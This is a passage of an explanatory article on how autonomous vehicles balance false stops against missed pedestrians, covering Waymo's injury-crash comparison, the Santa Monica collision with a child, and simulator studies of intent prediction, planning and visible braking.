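In a blog post of 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company's safety page covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over that distance, compared with the seven its cars had.

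The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's crash data comes from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and the comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The company did the analysis itself, but earlier versions of the method have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and outside researchers can download the data.

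Because seven is a small number, the data are compatible with a true reduction of about 84% to 97%, assuming the human figure is exactly right. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would fall to about 63 and the reduction to 89%.

The comparison has other limits. It does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

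The comparison's biggest gap in measuring yielding is that it counts only crashes in which something or someone touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo stops at a crosswalk and a driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian, the comparison leaves out the crash. It also leaves out the times a Waymo drives past someone waiting to cross or makes a pedestrian jump back.

Waymo's cars were involved in 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected with human drivers. These make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Unnecessary stops could be part of the reason, but the published totals don't show which vehicle was in front or why it had slowed.

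### Why a fleet average cannot isolate one change

Waymo's main figures combine all its driverless miles, under every version of the software. The company also expanded its service and made other changes to the cars while those miles accumulated. If better detection prevented some collisions while more assertive driving caused others, the figures would show only the net effect.

The cumulative percentage also responds little to a recent change in risk. An earlier version of Waymo's page gave a reduction of 92%, or 62 fewer pedestrian injury crashes, which implies about 67 expected and five actual. Between the two versions, human drivers would have had about 26 of these crashes, and Waymo's cars had about two. If a new yielding policy had doubled the risk over that period, Waymo's cars would have had about four crashes, and the cumulative reduction would have been 90% instead of 93%. Even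 four crashes would have been weak evidence of a higher risk, because a fleet that averages two will have four or more about one time in seven by chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk at the usual standard of statistical significance, Waymo would need to drive roughly 900 million miles under each policy. Its fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace testing each policy would take four and a half years.

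Assertive driving has not made Waymo's cars nearly as dangerous to pedestrians as the average human driver. Even if all seven crashes had happened in the second half of the mileage, the cars would have had about 85% fewer crashes in that half than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It is not known whether the cars would have hit even fewer people under the old policy.

Waymo could learn more by counting events that happen often. It could give the new behaviour to half its cars in a city, chosen at random, and compare how often pedestrians stop short, turn back or pass within a second of a moving car between the two groups. These events are only a proxy for injuries, but Waymo would have enough of them to compare within weeks.

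### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind the next vehicle, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit the child near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. The child had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

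The car stayed in its lane at first, unlike the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo says the car had slowed to less than 6 mph by the time it hit the child. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. Quick braking probably prevented a worse injury, though the comparison depends on Waymo's own model of a human driver.

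That comparison also starts with both drivers doing 17 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes as much distance as stopping completely from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²). On Waymo's figures, a car doing 15 mph that started braking at the same spot would have stopped before it reached the child.

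NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether a Waymo that struck a child was cautious enough, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation also covers how Waymo's cars respond to speed limits around schools and what the car did after the impact. NTSB is investigating separately and has not yet determined a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November on another NHTSA inquiry, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and concerns school buses.

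Neither agency has linked the Santa Monica collision to Waymo's more assertive driving. The vehicles in the queue may have hidden the child until moments before the impact. If so, a lower yield threshold would have made no difference, and only approaching the queue more slowly would have helped.

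## Can a vehicle make fewer false stops without missing more pedestrians?

A vehicle can make fewer false stops without missing more pedestrians if it predicts crossings better or makes its own plans easier to see, though the evidence so far comes mostly from simulators and small experiments. In one simulation, a car that used AI language models to infer pedestrians' intent made fewer false stops and had fewer close calls. In another test, a planner that accounted for pedestrians responding to the car saved time but left smaller safety margins. Early, visible braking helps people decide sooner, but there is no good evidence that displaying the car's uncertainty helps.

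### Moving the threshold or improving the prediction

On the invented street described earlier, the moderate setting led to 2.5 missed pedestrians and 95 false stops, while the cautious setting led to 0.5 missed pedestrians and 285 false stops. Adjusting the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better predictor could reduce false stops without missing more pedestrians. If it caught 99% of crossers with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the car would miss 0.5 pedestrians, the same as with the cautious setting, and make 95 false stops, which is 190 fewer.

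A fall in false stops alone doesn't show that the software has improved, because raising the threshold for stopping has the same effect. A fair comparison is to adjust the old software until it misses as many pedestrians as the new software, then count the false stops of each. If false stops and missed pedestrians both decrease on the same scenes, a change of threshold can't explain the result.

### Reading intent with language models

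Pu, Xie and Liu (2026), in *VLM-VPI*, tried to improve the prediction with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text. Their system works as follows:

1. When the car is in a junction and within 15 metres of a pedestrian, the software saves one camera image and a record of how both have moved so far.
2. The vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, turns the image into a written description of the person's position, posture, apparent gaze and approximate age.
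3. A second language model, GPT-OSS 20B, receives the description, the movement record and six worked examples from the PIE videos. The examples show a child, an adult and an older person, each once waiting and once crossing. The model then classifies the pedestrian as waiting or crossing and gives its reasons.
4. If the answer is "waiting", the car carries on. If it is "crossing", the car brakes harder the closer the person is. The braking distances are 40% longer for children and 20% longer for older people.

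The researchers compared this with a fixed rule and with three reduced versions of the system in the driving simulator CARLA. Each drove through 200 cases, and in 108 of them the pedestrian waited:

| | False alarms (of 108) | Conflicts (of 200) | Mean time through the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 8 | 124 | 13.5 s |
| Image only | 7 | 99 | 13.1 s |
| Movement only | 7 | 85 | 12.9 s |
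| Both, without examples | 4 | 57 | 12.2 s |
| Full system | 3 | 33 | 11.8 s |

The false-alarm rate fell from 7.4% with the fixed rule to 2.8% with the full system. But the fixed rule did nothing until the person was within 9.35 metres and then braked as hard as possible, so some of the drop in conflicts must come from the full system's earlier, gentler braking. The other four versions all braked the same way, so they give a better test of intent reading. Among those, conflicts fell from 99 to 33 and false alarms from 7 to 3, as we would expect if better prediction reduces both errors.

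The false-alarm result is based on very few cases. Even if the fixed rule also raised a false alarm in all three cases where the full system did, the two systems' results would differ in only five cases. If the systems were equally prone to false alarms, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would still happen about 6% of the time.

Fewer false alarms can't explain most of the time saved. When the pedestrian waited, the mean time fell from 11.2 seconds to 8.9, a total saving of about 248 seconds over 108 cases. There were only five fewer false alarms, so avoiding each one would have had to save about 50 seconds to account for that total. Some other difference in how the cars drove was probably responsible.

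The conflict count is also hard to interpret. Pu and colleagues define a conflict as a time to collision below two seconds, calculated from the distance between the car and the person and how fast that distance is shrinking. Taken literally, this definition would count nearly every car that passes someone at the kerb, because a car at 28 km/h covers 16 metres in two seconds. The full system passed 105 waiting pedestrians at close to normal speed but had only 33 conflicts in total, so the researchers presumably used a narrower measure than the one they describe.

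### Real scenes, delay and simulated people

Pu and colleagues also tested the system on 24 real scenes from PIE, separate from the six examples. It classified 21 correctly:

| Scenes | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who crossed | 10 of 12 |
| People who waited | 11 of 12 |
| Children | 6 of 8 |
| Adults under 65 | 8 of 8 |
| Older people | 7 of 8 |
| More than 15% of the body hidden | 4 of 6 |
| Less of the body hidden | 17 of 18 |

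The system missed 2 of 12 crossers, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 2% to 48%. It did worst on children and partly hidden people, for whom mistakes are particularly worrying, but each group had too few scenes to establish a difference. The test covered only classification, not driving with the system, and the examples and test scenes came from the same city.

Pu and colleagues don't report how long the two models take to answer, which could determine whether the design is usable. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds. A gentle stop takes 11.6 of those metres, which leaves the system about 0.4 seconds to produce an answer and apply the brakes. A hard stop would leave about 1.2 seconds. Together, the two models can write up to 756 tokens (words or parts of words). At 500 tokens a second, writing that many would take 1.5 seconds, during which the car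 would travel 12.6 metres.

The simulation may have hidden this problem because simulated time advanced only when the controlling program allowed it. If the program waited for the models to answer, the simulated car did not move during the delay. A developer could start the analysis much further away or ask for a one-word answer, but either change might affect accuracy.

The late start also keeps the system from using its gentlest braking for children. That level applies when a child is about 20 to 26 metres away, but the models don't run until the child is within 15 metres, so the car has to start with firmer braking.

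In a separate test with 60 simulated children, the longer braking distances cut conflicts from 10 to 4. With 60 older people, conflicts fell from 11 to 5. The predictions were the same with and without the longer distances, so the reduction came from extra caution. Pu and colleagues give no figures for any false stops or delay this caused. CARLA's standard walking program controlled every pedestrian, whatever their age, so the simulated children did not behave like real children, who can be much less predictable.

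That walking program limits the main results too. The 200 cases used pedestrians moving at 2 to 4 m/s, from a slow jog to a run, to make the encounters difficult. Real people change their minds when they see a car brake, and the standard program does not reproduce this well.

### Planning for a pedestrian who responds

A planner can also reduce unnecessary waiting by predicting how the pedestrian will respond to the car. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, built a controller of this kind, called IAMPDM. It estimates the likelihood of crossing from

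likelihood = 1 / (1 + e^(c − T))

Here T is the car's travel time to the meeting point minus the pedestrian's, in seconds. The researchers call T the time to collision, but it measures the pedestrian's head start. The constant c sets how cautious the pedestrian is.

As an invented example, suppose c is 2 and the pedestrian is two seconds' walk from the meeting point. If the car is 30 metres away and moving at 5 m/s, it takes six seconds to get there, so T is 4 and the likelihood is 0.88. If the car is 15 metres away at the same speed, T is 1 and the likelihood falls to 0.27. If it then slows to 2.5 m/s, T returns to 4 and the likelihood to 0.88. The planner can therefore predict that braking will probably lead the pedestrian to go.

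The controller multiplies this likelihood by a normal walking speed to predict how the person will move. It then searches for the accelerations that best balance comfort, speed and distance from the pedestrian, and repeats the search as the situation changes. The prediction is crude when the person is undecided. At a likelihood of 0.5, the model predicts they will walk at half speed, although a real person would probably either walk normally or stand still.

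IAMPDM also uses a separate score for crossing intent, from 0 to 1. Until the pedestrian enters the crossing zone, the controller multiplies both the weight it gives to safety and the minimum distance it must keep by this score. If the minimum distance is 3 metres and the score is 0.8, the car has to stay only 2.4 metres away. Once the pedestrian is in the crossing zone, the controller uses the full values.

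If the pedestrian stands still, the score shrinks over time:

current score = initial score × 0.9^(K × t)

where t is the time in seconds and K sets how quickly the car loses patience. With K at 1, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.28 after ten seconds, and the minimum distance falls from 2.4 metres to 0.84. This prevents a deadlock in which the car and the pedestrian each wait for the other. But someone who stands still may want to cross and be waiting for the car to stop properly. The formula treats that person in the same way as someone who has lost interest, and reduces the safety margin for both.

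### What the simulator comparison found

Varga and colleagues tested IAMPDM with 25 people in a room where a projector showed an approaching car. Sensors tracked each person's position, and participants used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross. The researchers compared IAMPDM with two other controllers. The conservative one ignored intent, stopped for anyone near the road if the car was close enough, and waited for a set time. The rule-based one applied simple thresholds to the joystick signal, for example yielding if intent was above 0.5.

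The main results come from two situations in which people started towards the road and then paused. In one they eventually crossed first, and in the other they let the car go first:

| | Conservative | Rule-based | IAMPDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, person crosses first | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Mean time, car goes first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Braking needed for a safe gap, person crosses first | 2.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
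| Braking needed for a safe gap, car goes first | 1.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| Overall preference (24 people) | 5 | 14 | 5 |

When the car went first, any stop was a false stop, and both controllers that used intent saved more than 12 seconds compared with the conservative car. However, the researchers chose how long the conservative car waited, and a shorter wait would have reduced the gap. The controllers that used intent also received information from the joystick that a real car would have to infer from the person's behaviour.

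When the person crossed first, IAMPDM was on average barely faster than the conservative controller. Its times varied widely, and in a few very long encounters, people hesitated partway across and the car kept adjusting its speed. The time difference between IAMPDM and the simple rules was not statistically significant in either situation.

The time savings came with smaller safety margins. Both controllers that used intent had higher values for the braking needed than the conservative one, indicating more critical encounters, though the difference was statistically significant only when the car went first. The average time to collision also fell from about 42 seconds to about 8, but this exaggerates the change because the formula gives a stationary car an enormous time to collision.

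This experiment shows that using intent can shorten encounters, but not that a car can do so without missing more pedestrians. It also gives little reason to prefer the more complicated planner at a simple crossing. Varga and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing IAMPDM in more complex scenes, where its ability to look ahead might matter more.

### Braking that people can see

A car and a pedestrian can both lose time when each waits to see what the other will do. Researchers at the University of Leeds studied the pedestrian's decision with a drift diffusion model. According to IET, a British engineering body, the model assumes that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decide. The evidence includes the car's distance and speed, whether it is slowing down and whether it flashes its headlights.

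Suppose a person crosses once they have six units of evidence that a car is yielding. If slight slowing provides one unit a second and clear braking provides three, the person takes six seconds to decide when the car slows slightly and two when it brakes clearly. Real evidence is noisy, so the same person's decision time would vary. As in Sequential Chicken, the stand-off ends sooner when one side clearly gives way.

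Experiments with people support this. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reports that people started crossing earlier when a car stopped 8 metres away than when it stopped 4 metres away, at the same approach speed. The car that stopped further away had also started braking earlier, so either cue could have caused the difference.

*Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) reviews other studies with similar results. In one, by Dietrich and colleagues, people crossed earlier when a car braked hard and early than when it slowed at a constant rate. In another, by Risto and colleagues, people felt comfortable crossing when drivers slowed early, lost a lot of speed and stopped well short of the crosswalk.

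But early braking is harder to notice. Sripada describes an experiment in which most people could detect braking by a nearby car travelling at 15 km/h, but not by a more distant one at 40 km/h. Pedestrians may therefore respond little at first to a car that starts braking very gently from far away. Late, hard braking is easier to see but more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to start early enough for a comfortable stop, brake more at the beginning, and stop well back from the crosswalk.

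Clear braking also helps the car recognise a false stop. Suppose half the people at a kerb want to cross. If the car yields clearly, 90% of those who want to cross start within two seconds, so someone still standing there after that has only a 9% chance of wanting to cross. If the car slows in a confusing way, only 40% start in that time, and the chance is 38%. The car therefore has much better grounds for moving off after a clear yield, at first slowly enough that it could stop again within about a metre.

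Sripada tested a less familiar signal, in which the car shifts sideways within its lane. The analysis included 638 people, after filtering, who watched videos online and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. A sideways shift that meant "yielding" made them more willing to cross, whether the car moved towards the pedestrian or away. This suggests that people can learn either version, but the signal could be dangerous if companies chose opposite directions.

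### Should the car display its doubt?

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, investigated whether a car should tell pedestrians how confident it is. In virtual reality, 26 people stood beside a two-lane street at night as an automated car approached. The car always stopped and projected a green crosswalk onto the road. It expressed its confidence in one of four ways:

- A screen on the front showed "Pedestrian Detected" and "90%", and the car braked steadily.
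- The screen showed the same words and "20%", and the car again braked steadily.
- With no number on display, the car slowed from 11 to 4 m/s, sped up to 6 and then stopped. This was meant to express high confidence.
- The car slowed to 2 m/s, sped up to 7 and then stopped, to express low confidence.

People felt safer and trusted the car more when it showed its confidence as a number rather than through its movement. They also rated high confidence better than low. Some thought the uneven braking was a fault or that the car had changed its mind.

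This doesn't establish that displaying uncertainty helps. The experiment didn't include a car that braked steadily without showing a percentage, so the better ratings for the screen may have come from the smoother braking or the words "Pedestrian Detected". The researchers measured opinions rather than how quickly people crossed. Because the car always stopped, they also couldn't test whether a low percentage would protect someone from a car that was about to make a mistake.

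In interviews, twelve people said the information made them feel safer, but ten said it made them feel less safe. Four thought the percentage was the battery level. One person would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. If a car is already going to stop, a low number could make people wait longer and so prolong the stop. The percentage would also have to be calibrated to mean anything.

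The experiment gives a better reason to avoid hesitant movement. Pedestrians mainly need to know what the car will do, and the car can make this clear by slowing down steadily, even when it can't predict whether they will cross.

### How to test a change

A developer who wants to compare two policies should run both on the same scenes and count both errors. Suppose 500 simulated people cross in front of the car, with these results:

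| | New policy yields in time | New policy misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy yields in time** | 487 | 1 |
| **Old policy misses** | 9 | 3 |

The old policy misses 12 people and the new one misses four. In ten cases only one policy misses the person, the old one nine times and the new one once. Only these ten cases help to show which policy is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Testing the policies on separate sets of scenes would give weaker evidence, because one set might be harder.

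The table also shows one person whom only the new policy missed. A developer should find out why before releasing the change, even though there were fewer misses overall. The developer would need about 3,000 crossings without such a miss to be 95% confident that the new policy causes them in fewer than one crossing in 1,000. The test also needs many people who stay on the kerb, so that the developer can compare false stops in the same way.

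The developer should report results for children and partly hidden pedestrians separately. Suppose children make up 10% of the people who cross. If a change cuts the miss rate for adults from 4% to 2% but raises it for children from 4% to 10%, the overall rate still falls, from 4% to 2.8%. The developer should also test with people who are completely hidden until the last moment, because a test that starts when the sensors detect someone can't measure whether the car approached too fast.

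Recorded scenes are useful for comparing predictions, but the people in them responded to the car that made the recording. If the new car would have braked earlier, the video can't show whether the person would then have crossed. Testing that requires simulated pedestrians who respond to the car. The developer should start both cars' runs from the same positions with the same random settings, and repeat each scene many times because the runs will diverge once the cars behave differently.

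*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes one such pedestrian. Every 0.3 seconds, the software chooses whether the pedestrian stops, walks, runs or steps back, using imperfect estimates of the nearest vehicles' movements. The pedestrian may hesitate at the kerb, or start to cross and then retreat. The researchers warn that tests with scripted pedestrians can understate risk because they leave out this behaviour.

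In simulated traffic that was not programmed to yield to pedestrians, vehicles hit the new simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of runs and CARLA's standard one in 23.3%. Both rates are far higher than in real life. A car can perform badly only because the simulated person behaves unrealistically, so the standard pedestrian's higher rate doesn't make it a better safety test.

The new model is also limited to one person at a crosswalk. It does not represent where people are looking, how they respond to traffic signals or how pedestrians influence one another. The researchers have not yet adapted it to different ages, so a good result with it would not show that a car is safe around children.
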